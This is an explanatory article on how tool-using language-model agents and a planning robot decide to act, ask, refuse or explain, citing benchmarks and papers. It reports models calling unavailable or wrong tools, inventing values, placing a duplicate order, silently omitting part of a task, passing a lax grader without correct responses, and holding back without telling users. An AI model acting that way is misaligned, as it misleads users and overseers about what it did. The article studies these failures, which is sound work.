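Liu and colleagues use the term "structural alignment bias" for a tendency to call a tool whenever the details of a request fill its parameters, whether or not the tool serves the request's purpose. They suspected that earlier tests had missed this bias because they paired requests with random tools, whose parameters rarely fit. They therefore built 101 templates for groups of tools that take the same parameters but serve different purposes, such as sale checkers for different consoles, and paired each request with a wrong tool from the same group as the right one. This gave 5,050 cases in which any tool call is a mistake.

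With random tools, the five models tested made a call in at most 0.16% of cases. With sibling tools, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%. Adding parameters that the request could fill raised it further, up to 90.4% with four extra parameters.

To test whether the matching parameters caused the calls, the researchers replaced one parameter with another that the request didn't mention. The tool was still useless for the request, but Qwen3-8B called it 58% less often and Watt-Tool-8B 83% less often. This is hard to explain if the models were deciding only by the tool's purpose.

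The researchers then identified two sets of attention connections in the models, the links through which a model passes information between parts of its input. One set helps the model check the tool's purpose, and the other helps it match details with parameters. The researchers' remedy strengthens the first set and weakens the second while the model runs. They compared it with a prompt that told the model to refuse if no tool was suitable. The figures are the percentage of cases with a wrong call, on tools they had not used to find the connections.

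| Model | Original parameters: unchanged | With prompt | Rebalanced | Four extra parameters: unchanged | With prompt | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 27.1 | 8.3 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4 | 19.9 | 4.3 | 82.4 | 66.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4 | 24.3 | 5.6 | 91.0 | 65.7 | 21.2 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0 | 39.1 | 3.4 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 11.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 12.7 |

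Rebalancing worked much better than the prompt, which barely helped the two models specialised in tool calling. It did little harm to scores on a general test of tool use, where the largest drop was from 71% to 67%, for Qwen3-8B. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't have, but they could still compare the request with the proposed call before running it. "PlayStation" appears in the request but not in the call, so a check for dropped words should flag the call.

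All five models are small, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Larger models have made the same kind of mistake, although stronger ones have come out since they were tested. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models only irrelevant tools. A group of leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly refrained from calling a tool 80.2% of the time on average, while open-source models averaged 62.5%.

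Checking how sure the model is will not catch every wrong tool call. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked Gemma-3-4B for the area of a triangle when its only tool was a body-mass-index calculator. The model called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Its measured uncertainty was too low to trigger an alarm.

T-Lens, their remedy, decides whether to stop a call after the model has proposed it but before it runs. It reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes internally, just before the answer begins. An existing technique can translate words into directions in this space of numbers. The researchers contrasted words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" with their opposites to get a direction for "this tool does not fit the request". They then split it into a part that reflects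 uncertainty and a part that reflects whether the tool applies. The score for a call is

s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e),

where u measures the uncertainty part, a the applicability part and e how unsure the model is about the words it generates. The function z puts all three on a common scale, based on calls for requests that did need a tool. T-Lens withholds the call if s exceeds a threshold.

Malagnino and colleagues tested T-Lens on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark for tool calling, with 14 configurations of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They set the threshold to block 5% of the needed calls. T-Lens then stopped 52% of inappropriate calls, compared with 35% for output uncertainty alone and 37% for the best earlier method that needed no labelled examples. On two other benchmarks, without new directions, it stopped 55% and 17% of inappropriate calls.

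T-Lens also reports which signals were unusual. When it reported applicability, 76% of the withheld calls were inappropriate, compared with 51% when it reported only output uncertainty, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence. About half of the calls in the latter group should therefore have gone ahead. T-Lens also lets through nearly half of the wrong calls, so in a hospital robot it could only supplement the word and type checks. Its advantage is that it does not need a formal goal, which many tool-calling agents never write.

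### Missing functions and missing parameters

An agent that notices a problem still has to identify whether its model can't represent the request or the request is missing information. If the robot has no action for heating, asking for more details about the soup won't help. If the nurse hasn't named a room, refusing is premature because the robot can ask which one.

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models make this distinction, using BFCL's multi-turn conversations. In 200 of them, a function that the request needs is unavailable for one turn, and the model should refuse. In another 200, the user leaves out a required detail, and the model should ask for it. The benchmark supplies the missing function or detail in the next turn.

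BFCL's own grader does not check whether the model refused or asked a question. It compares the state of the simulated system with a reference after each turn, but skips turns where the reference contains no action, which are the turns that call for a refusal or a question. A model can invent a card number, make a useless call, receive the real number a turn later and still pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted how often each model gave the right kind of response at any point in the conversation. The table shows these percentages beside the grader's pass rates.

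| Model | Function missing: refused | Function missing: passed | Detail missing: asked | Detail missing: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5 | 45.5 | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 97.5 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.0 | 69.5 | 85.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.0 | 45.5 | 91.0 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.5 | 42.0 | 76.0 | 42.5 |
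| xLAM-2-8b | 10.0 | 73.5 | 19.5 | 65.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 74.5 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

When a pass rate exceeds the rate of correct responses, the difference is the minimum share of conversations that passed without a correct response. For xLAM-2-8b with a missing function, this share is at least 63.5% (73.5% − 10.0%). It may be higher, because some conversations with a refusal may have failed. The xLAM models, which their developers trained specifically for tool calling, have the highest pass rates in the table and rarely refuse or ask.

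Most of the general-purpose models often respond with a question but much less often with a refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking for a detail resembles ordinary conversation, while refusing goes against training that rewards models for making calls. GPT-5.4 is an exception, with more refusals than questions. The counts are somewhat inflated because they rely on typical phrases and include a refusal or question in any turn, even the wrong one.

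The researchers also had two separate instances of Claude Opus 4.7 review 200 cases as raters. In 78 of these cases, xLAM-2-8b should have refused but did not, and in 92.3% of those 78 it called the unavailable function. In one case, a user wanted to buy Tesla shares while the function for placing orders was missing. The model called it anyway, with the correct share, price and quantity. When the function became available again, the model placed the order a second time, which left a duplicate in the simulated account.

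A program can easily detect a call to an absent function by comparing the function's name with the current tool list. A PDDL parser does the same for undefined actions. This name check would have stopped nearly all of the audited xLAM calls, although the program would still have to tell the user why nothing happened.

Other mistakes don't produce an undefined name. In another conversation, a user asked Qwen3-8B to fill up the car and start the engine, but the refuelling function was missing. The model started the engine and didn't mention the fuel. Every call it made was valid, so only comparing the calls with the request would reveal the omission. When the refuelling function was available but the user hadn't said how much fuel to add, the model correctly asked for the number of litres.

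Invented details are also hard to catch from the call alone. A made-up card number has the right type and would pass an argument check. The agent needs to record where each value came from and reject any that didn't come from the user or an earlier tool result.

Zhao and colleagues tried something similar on six models, with a detector that flagged calls to absent functions and values the model had not been given. When they replaced a flagged call with a fixed statement of abstention, only in the turn where a refusal or question was due, pass rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. When they instead withdrew the first flagged call, wherever it occurred, and told the model to respond without a tool, pass rates fell in 11 of 12. The detector often flagged calls in turns where a tool call was the right response. The successful version found the correct turn using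 the benchmark's labels, which a deployed agent doesn't have.

An earlier test also found that missing details and missing tools require different kinds of help. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed either details or tools from tasks and asked models whether they had what they needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed missing details in 42% of cases and missing tools in 70%, while GPT-4o noticed them in 18% and 6%. Letting the models turn to a person during the task substantially raised the success rate when details were missing, but hardly raised it when a tool was missing, even if a person could easily have done the tool's work.

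## Choosing between refusing, asking, extending and falling back

Suppose the hospital robot has detected that it can't represent "Bring the blue flask" because its model has no predicate for colour. Its inventory lists one flask, in room 3. The robot could bring that flask, ask the nurse whether it is the one she means, or tell her that it can't help. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

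### Acting, asking and refusing

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, B the benefit if it is, L the loss if it is not, and c the cost of a question whose answer settles the matter. If refusing counts as 0, the expected values are

- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − c
- refusing: 0

To calculate the value of asking, we assume that the agent acts after a "yes" and refuses after a "no". It incurs c in both cases but never incurs L.

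Subtracting one line from another gives two conditions for asking, and the agent should ask only if both hold. Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)L > c, that is, when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the loss from asking. Asking is better than refusing when pB > c.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the robot is 80% sure that the listed flask is the right one. The robot gains 10 points for a correct delivery and loses 1 for asking a question. It loses 50 for delivering the wrong flask if the nurse might use the contents without checking, but only 2 if she would notice at once and send it back.

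| Choice | Value when L = 50 | Value when L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the listed flask | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Ask first | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The robot is equally confident in both cases, but it should ask in one and act in the other. The better choice changes at L = 5, where the expected loss from a wrong guess equals the loss from asking. A rule such as "act if at least 80% sure" would therefore be wrong for one of the two flasks.

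Asking is worth more if the robot can act on a "no". Suppose the nurse replies that she means a different flask and says where it is, and the robot can fetch it. Asking is then worth B − c, or 9, and it beats acting whenever (1 − p)(B + L) > c. With L = 2, the left side is 2.4, which is more than c, so the robot should ask after all.

Developers sometimes recommend asking more often than this. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework for AI agents from Meta, proposes that an agent clarify the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, this includes cases where a mistake would do less harm than the question. The framework also calls for agents that learn their users' preferences, partly so that they have to ask less. If the robot has learned that this nurse nearly always means the flask in room 3, p might rise to 0.99. The expected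 loss would then fall to 0.5 even with L = 50, and the robot could go without asking.

### Extending the model or handing the task over

Request D, "Warm the soup", is different because no answer from the nurse would give the robot the heating action it lacks. With p close to 0, asking is worth about −c, which is less than refusing is worth.

An engineer could extend the model with an action for using the kitchen microwave. Let v be the cost of writing and checking the extension, and e the chance that an error remains and causes the loss L when the robot uses it. Over n requests, the extension is worth

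n[(1 − e)B − eL] − v.

Take B = 10 and L = 50 again, with e = 0.05 and v = 40. Each request then brings an average gain of 7, so the total gain exceeds v on the sixth request. If the ward wants warm soup only once a year, refusing may be more sensible. If e were 0.2, each use would lose 2 on average, so the extension would never make up for v, however often it was used. The break-even point is e = B/(B + L), which is one in six here. Better checking lowers e but raises v, and the extra checking is usually worthwhile when L is large.

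A fallback is worth hB − f, where h is the probability that the prepared behaviour gets the job done and f is the time and other resources it uses, in the same units as B. If a nurse warms the soup nine times out of ten and her time counts as 4, handing it to her is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. For a single bowl, that is much better than an extension that uses 40. A safe stop has h = 0, so it is worth −f and can be the best choice only when every alternative is worth less, for example when the robot is carrying the soup and has lost track of where it is.

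### Reversibility, urgency and an absent user

A mistake costs less if someone notices it in time to undo it. Let m be the chance of that, u the cost of undoing the mistake and H the harm if nobody does. Then

L = mu + (1 − m)H.

With u = 2 and H = 50, L falls below 5 only when m exceeds about 94%. So the robot should bring the unconfirmed flask without asking only if it can count on the nurse to almost always check it. The fact that a mistake is reversible in principle doesn't justify skipping the question if people usually miss the mistake.

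OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives similar advice without numbers. It lists considerations for controlling side effects, including avoiding irreversible actions in favour of reversible ones, and weighs them against finishing the task quickly and well.

Urgency reduces the value of asking because the benefit may shrink while the agent waits. If the flask is worth only 2.5 by the time the nurse replies, asking is worth 1. That is still better than refusing, and better than acting when L = 50, but when L = 2 it is far below the 7.6 from going at once. Urgency can also make refusing worse. If arriving with nothing is worth −10 and nobody is available to answer, bringing the uncertain flask, at −2, is better than refusing.

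If a reply comes with probability a, and the robot does nothing without one, asking is worth apB − c. With the original numbers, this is positive when a exceeds one in eight, so a call at three in the morning may be worth making even if the nurse probably won't pick up. However, c may be higher at that hour, particularly if the call wakes the patients.

### Estimating p and L

The agent often needs only rough estimates. With B = 10, L = 50 and c = 1, asking is best for any p between 0.1 and 0.98, so a robot that is badly wrong about p may still choose correctly.

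Outcomes that have no symbol in the domain model are much harder to handle. Suppose the inventory lists two flasks and the robot divides all its probability between them. A third flask, in a storeroom missing from the map, then gets a probability of zero, even if it is the one the nurse wants. The model can also omit losses. In request E, the delivery that would wake a patient at night, a program that calculated L from the domain model would leave out the lost sleep and so recommend acting without asking.

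A catch-all entry helps estimate p. Like the value OTHER that AWS recommends for incomplete lists, an entry for "something not listed" can have its own probability. Past requests could supply a first estimate. If one in twenty nurses who asked for equipment turned out to mean an unlisted item, 0.05 is a reasonable start. The entry's loss is much harder to estimate, because the entry might cover both a spare water jug and a bottle of acid, and because a log can't contain accidents that haven't happened yet. Designers can set L by hand for whole classes of errands, high for medicines and low for linen. They will miss things too, but they can use everyday knowledge, such as the fact that patients sleep.

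### Decision processes with undiscovered actions

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) studied an agent that knows it is missing some actions but doesn't know which. They added an "explore" action to the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent didn't know it had. In chess, exploring would mean spending time thinking.

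The agent has a discovery probability D(j, t), its chance of finding a new action on try number t if j actions remain to be found and all earlier tries failed. If one action is missing, the chance that t tries all fail is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t)).

Whether this product shrinks to zero depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities over all tries. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act almost as well as an agent that knew every action from the start. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this in general, because there is always some chance that the agent never finds the missing action.

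In their example, the agent has one known action and one missing one. It even knows that the missing action earns more. Its discovery probability is 1/(t + 1)², so the first try succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9 and so on. After t tries, the chance of having found nothing is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is 75% after one try and about 55% after ten. It gets ever closer to 50% but never reaches it, so however long the agent searches, its chance of finding the better action stays below one half.

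If the probability of discovery on try t falls more slowly, as 1/(t + 1), the chance of having found nothing after t tries is also 1/(t + 1). This chance is 5% after nineteen tries, and the agent can make it arbitrarily small by continuing to try.

Even when learning is possible, it can take a very long time. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm keeps exploring a state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For the hospital robot's 45 reachable states and δ = 0.05, the target is about 8.2. If every try has a 10% chance of success, the robot needs 82 tries per state. If the chance on try t is 1/(t + 1), it needs roughly 5,500. A constant chance is realistic when the robot tests random movements from a finite, well-understood set, and the researchers give learning to fly a helicopter as an example. Where discovery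 would take too long, they conclude that human engineers must design the actions. For the soup, an engineer should add the heating action instead of leaving the robot to discover it through random arm movements.

There are two good reasons not to apply these results directly to the robot. First, the agent has to know that it is unaware of something. The robot can infer this from an unmatched word such as "warm", but request E contains no such word, so the robot has no reason to explore. Second, the algorithm needs the discovery probabilities as an input, and it is hard to see where a robot would get the probability of discovering an action that nobody has described to it.

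The proofs also assume that actions are no harder to find when more of them are missing. In a counterexample by Halpern and colleagues, the chance of finding an action falls as the number missing rises, and each further action earns more than the last. An agent that doesn't know how many are missing can still have at least a 90% chance of earning only a tenth of what is possible, however long it searches.

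Safety is a more serious concern. *MDPs with Unawareness* defines success as a high long-run average reward, so a few disasters during learning hardly affect the result. In a hospital, a high average would not make up for those disasters. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) uses a version of the model in which becoming aware of a useful action enables an agent to perform it safely. But finding the microwave's start button does not by itself enable a robot to use it safely.

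### Revising probabilities after a discovery

When the agent discovers a new possibility, it has to give it a probability and lower those of the old ones. Under reverse Bayesianism, a rule the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, the agent lowers the old probabilities by the same proportion, so the ratios between them don't change.

Suppose the robot gives one listed flask a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, then finds a third in a storeroom. If it gives the third 0.5, the others drop to 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is still four times as likely as the second. The rule preserves this ratio but doesn't determine the 0.5. It also applies only after the discovery, so the robot can't use it to decide how much to allow for flasks it hasn't found.

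The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality doesn't always require the old ratios to stay fixed. In the hospital, the third flask might be on a shelf labelled "blue set", next to an empty space that matches the second flask. The robot should then consider the second flask more likely relative to the first. A defender of the rule can answer that the label is ordinary evidence, which the robot should process separately. But the robot found the flask and the label together, and it isn't obvious how to separate the new possibility from the new evidence.

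### The case for refusing everything outside the model

If nobody can quantify L, a designer may prefer an agent that refuses every request its model can't represent. An engineer can then list everything the agent might do, and any proof about the model covers all the agent's planned actions. Refusals also reveal gaps in the model that a lucky guess would hide.

Developers of language models accept part of this argument. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution for its Claude models acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and the company keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the result, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An agent would need these facts to estimate p and L, so a fixed default may do better than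 a new calculation each time.

However, strict refusal gives up 7.6 per request in the flask example with L = 2. It also works only when the agent detects the misfit, so even the strictest robot would carry out request E.

### The case for judgment where the rules run out

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favours relying on a model's good judgment over giving it clear rules and decision procedures, apart from a few hard constraints. Anthropic wants Claude to find the best action "in situations that such rules might fail to anticipate", and compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. The comparison suits a language model better than a PDDL planner, which lacks an experienced nurse's knowledge of what soup is for and represents only which room it is in.

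Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, an assistant given instructions beyond its capabilities should be open about what it can't do and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. The document also describes a forced fit, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask when appropriate.

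OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 edition, calls for models that use sound judgment when their instructions don't cover a case, but still follow what people intend and accept human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on this tension. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, but one that privately decides what a person "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may raise overlooked consequences but should leave the decision to the user.

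For request E, this would mean telling the nurse that the trip may wake a patient and letting her decide. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating. A robot forbidden to enter room 3 couldn't send another robot in its place.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, which makes them poor guides to difficult cases. He also thinks the new edition is still mainly a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character. Both companies are describing the behaviour they want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match its description.

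In a formally constrained agent, the planner or tool list can strictly limit what the agent does, while a language model decides whether to refuse, ask, propose an extension or call a nurse. A poor choice among these responses will usually waste someone's time. The danger is greater when the same language model also writes the planner's goals, because it can force a request into terms that don't fit, which can produce a wrong plan that breaks no rule. The checks on its translations should therefore run every time, and the language model should not be able to skip them.

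## Refusing and saying what is missing

If the hospital robot refuses a request by saying only "Sorry, I can't do that", the nurse has to guess whether to rephrase it, fetch a key, call an engineer or carry the tray herself. In a good refusal, the robot tells her what it can't do and which part of the request it can still carry out. It also tells her whether the obstacle is in the world, the domain model or the robot's permissions, and what would remove that obstacle.

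| Request | What the robot can't do | Where the obstacle lies | What would remove it | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: take tray1 to room 4, with the link to room 4 missing | Reach room 4 | In the building or in the map (the robot can't tell which) | Someone opens the ward or corrects the map | Leave the tray in the corridor |
| D: warm the soup | Heat anything | In the model, and perhaps in the robot's hardware | An engineer adds a heating action, or a nurse heats the soup | Deliver the soup once it is warm |
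| Take tray1 to room 3 during an isolation period | Enter room 3 | In the permissions | The period ends, or someone with authority lifts the rule | Leave the tray in the corridor |

The robot should usually offer to do the part of the request it can handle, then wait for an answer. Suppose a nurse asks it to take the cold soup out of room 3 and bring back hot soup. It can do the first half, but doing only that would leave the patient with no soup.

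Explaining a refusal also affects what people think of the robot. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) cites earlier studies in which merely acknowledging a limitation reduced the damage to people's opinion of the robot.

### Finding the smallest change that would restore a plan

For an unsolvable request such as B, a planner can work out what would remove the obstacle. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, define an excuse as a change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. Take a task with objects C, initial state s₀ and goal g. An excuse is a pair (C′, s′) such that

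- C ⊆ C′, so it may add objects but not remove any,
- a plan leads from s′ to g, and
- no fact that differs between s₀ and s′ could by itself complete the goal.

Without the last condition, the easiest excuse for B would be that the tray is already in room 4.

Adding a single connection to room 4, from the corridor, the kitchen or room 3, would make B solvable. If we add connected(corridor, room4), the planner returns the original five-step plan. The plan doesn't need the reverse connection because the delivery ends in room 4. If an engineer added only the facts in the excuse, the robot would be unable to leave room 4.

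The hospital file also allows a nonsensical excuse, which adds at(r1, room4) while the robot is still in the corridor. The robot is then in two places, so it can drive from the corridor to the kitchen, pick up the tray and put it down in room 4 without driving there. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid this by giving each object a single location variable, so that a change moves the robot instead of duplicating it.

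An agent can find excuses by setting up a second planning problem with extra actions, each of which changes one fact or activates one spare object. The planner may use these only before the first ordinary action. Each extra action costs more than all the ordinary actions together, so a planner that minimises total cost changes as little as it can. The extra actions in its plan are the excuse.

In request B, all three connections carry the same penalty, so the planner picks the one that leaves the shortest plan. A door between the kitchen and room 4 would shorten the delivery to four steps, so the planner would report that door as missing, although it probably never existed. The definition allows a separate penalty for each fact, but the implementation assigns the same penalty to every fact of one kind. It seems safer for the robot to list all three possibilities and let someone who knows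 the building choose.

The smallest change can also be an unhelpful explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in room 0 can't enter room 1 because door 1 is locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, behind door 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Unlocking door 1 would be enough, but the robot could do that itself if it had the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore prefer an excuse that accounts for other excuses, and trace the causes back until they find no better one or the causes form a circle. Here they form a circle, because the robot could get the key to door 2 if door 2 were open, and could open door 2 if it had that key. Göbelbecker and colleagues count both door 2 being open and the robot having its key as good excuses.

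They tested the method on planning-competition problems with facts or objects deleted. A fast search that doesn't always find the lowest-cost excuse took a few seconds on most problems, though some warehouse problems took over ten minutes. On one logistics problem, it found an excuse of cost 5.5 in about a second, while the search for the lowest-cost excuse took 29 minutes to find one of cost 4.5. If a nurse is waiting, the slightly worse excuse is clearly preferable.

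The method can't help with request D, because nobody can write the goal, so there is no planning task to change. If an engineer added only a predicate for being warm, the only fact that would help is warm(soup), which the definition excludes because it completes the goal. Adding a microwave to the object list wouldn't help either, since no action uses one. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge that a missing action is sometimes the better explanation, but they don't change actions because there are far more ways to change them than to change the initial state. If no change to the facts or objects would produce a plan, the robot can still tell the engineer to look at the actions.

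### Isolating the instructions that conflict

Some requests fail because their parts contradict each other. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that explains such failures in ordinary language, with a hospital robot as the example. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version. It translates a person's instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold and what must eventually happen, and tries to construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy them.

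If no such controller exists, the system looks for a minimal core, a set of requirements that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were dropped. Suppose the instructions are "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera". One of the system's methods removes the safety rules one at a time and checks whether the goal becomes achievable. Removing the camera rule changes nothing, so the method discards it. Removing the ban on the kitchen makes the visit possible, so the ban belongs to the core. Because the system records which sentence produced each formula, it can quote the two conflicting instructions to the user.

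A core can include instructions that look harmless. In another example, a user forbids the camera in restricted areas, tells the robot to avoid the lounge, starts it in a hallway and wants the camera on at all times. The system lists the lounge rule as part of the conflict because the lounge is unrestricted, and without the rule the robot could switch on the camera while moving there from the hallway.

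The core doesn't determine which instruction to give up, so the person has to choose. It also covers only one goal at a time. When a user asked a robot to deliver meals to all patient rooms but banned it from public rooms, including a hallway it needed, the system explained only why it couldn't deliver to the first room. A robot could run the planner separately for each room to find out what it can still do.

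Some instructions conflict only in certain circumstances. A robot told "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" will succeed unless the user walks into the kitchen. Lignos and colleagues let the user explore such cases in a game where the user plays the robot and the program controls the surroundings. It would be better to tell a nurse in a hurry that the robot can follow her as long as she stays out of the kitchen.

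A refusal can be useful even when it gives the wrong reason. Fourteen people used the system to command a simulated search robot. When someone told it to walk, it replied "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk", because nobody had linked that verb to its movement action. The robot could move, but the reply identified the word that had caused the trouble, so users switched to "go" or "move". The system understood 94.1% of the 559 commands analyzed, but this figure doesn't measure how well it refuses, because Lignos and colleagues had excluded commands that the robot couldn't perform.

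### Grounds for rejecting a command

A robot may also have to refuse something it could do. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a command:

1. Knowledge: it knows how to do the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now.
4. Social role: its relationship with the speaker obliges it to.
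5. Permissibility: doing it would not violate a norm.

Their program checks these in a slightly different order. It first looks for a known procedure, then checks obligation and permissibility, and only then attempts the action. If the attempt fails, it looks up the reason. Checking permission before capacity makes sense because a robot might otherwise start a forbidden action just to find out whether it can do it.

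In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot turned on its sonar, found nothing to step on and refused because there was "no support ahead". When the person repeated the command, the robot had this fact in memory and rejected the command as unsafe without trying. The person then promised to catch it. The program treated the promise as an exception to the safety rule, and the robot walked. A hospital robot would have to be more careful about whose promises it accepts. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) also requires a robot to check whether the speaker is authorised to give the command.

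Stopping at the first failed check saves computation, but it can waste people's time. Suppose the hospital forbids robots to handle hot liquids. A robot asked to warm the soup would report only that it has no action for this, and an engineer might spend a day adding one before anyone learned that the rules forbid it. The robot should check the other grounds for refusal where it can do so without acting, and report every obstacle it finds.

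Briggs and Scheutz wrote the program's explanations partly by hand and presented the work as a proof of concept, without testing whether people found the refusals helpful. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that the phrasing of a refusal also matters when a command would violate a norm.

### Why "no plan" does not mean "impossible"

For request B, the planner's proof that no plan exists applies only to what the two files describe. To conclude that the delivery is impossible, the robot would also need to know that the map includes every door, that no unlisted object would help, and that nobody could give the robot another action.

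It can't always establish the second of these. Göbelbecker and colleagues proved that if an excuse may add any number of objects, no program can decide in every case whether an excuse exists. New objects can serve as the memory cells of a simulated computer, so such a program could decide whether any computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. With a reasonable limit on new objects, the question is about as hard as ordinary planning, but a "no" then rules out only excuses within that limit.

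The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a system that guesses at missing objects and effects and tests its guesses. The paper describes proving a task impossible in an open world as "generally intractable". HUME assumes that every task is achievable and doesn't let its language model declare one impossible, because the model might do so too early. It stops after a fixed number of attempts, and the robot can then report only that it found no way to do the task in that many tries.

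Stronger claims are sometimes justified. The robot can say that no plan can put one tray in two rooms at the same moment. It can also report that the building has no door to room 4 if someone has declared the `connected` facts complete and the floor plan behind them is up to date. In most other cases, it should name the source of its conclusion, for example by saying that its map shows no route, because the nurse may know that the map is out of date.

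### AgentAbstain

Language-model agents don't always refuse when they should, even when they have the information they need. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment. The agent should carry out the first task. In the second, it should refuse or ask for clarification, not just stop without an explanation, and it must not take the critical action, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

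An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts fails the second version of every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, in a statistical tie with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the first versions and held back correctly in 65.4% of the second. The figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%, making it the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

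The kind of problem made a large difference. The table gives the mean paired score of the 17 models, in percent.

| What is wrong in the second version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The tools can't do the task, e.g. they can read but not write a file format | 67 |
| An essential tool keeps failing | 56 |
| A risk comes to light during the task | 55 |
| A detail is missing, e.g. which patient's record to send | 51 |
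| The request is ambiguous, e.g. "Clean up my Gmail" | 39 |
| The action has serious consequences that the user may not have considered | 36 |
| The requirements contradict each other | 33 |
| The evidence conflicts, e.g. the user gives 2 pm for a meeting but the calendar shows 3 pm | 28 |

The first row is the closest to request D. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, held back in every insufficient-tool task whose normal version they had handled correctly. Conflicting evidence is harder to spot because every tool works and every call is valid. The hospital robot's planner wouldn't detect such a conflict either, so the program that updates its state has to detect it first.

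Some answers the benchmark counts as correct are debatable. Its example of contradictory requirements is a user who is going to Paris on a certain day and wants a flight leaving Paris the same day, which is odd but possible. Three annotators nevertheless rated between 94% and 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed, so questionable cases probably explain only a small part of the low scores.

In 59.9% of the runs that called for restraint, the agents held back and told the user they wouldn't do the task. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, they held back without telling the user, who might then wait for a result that never comes.

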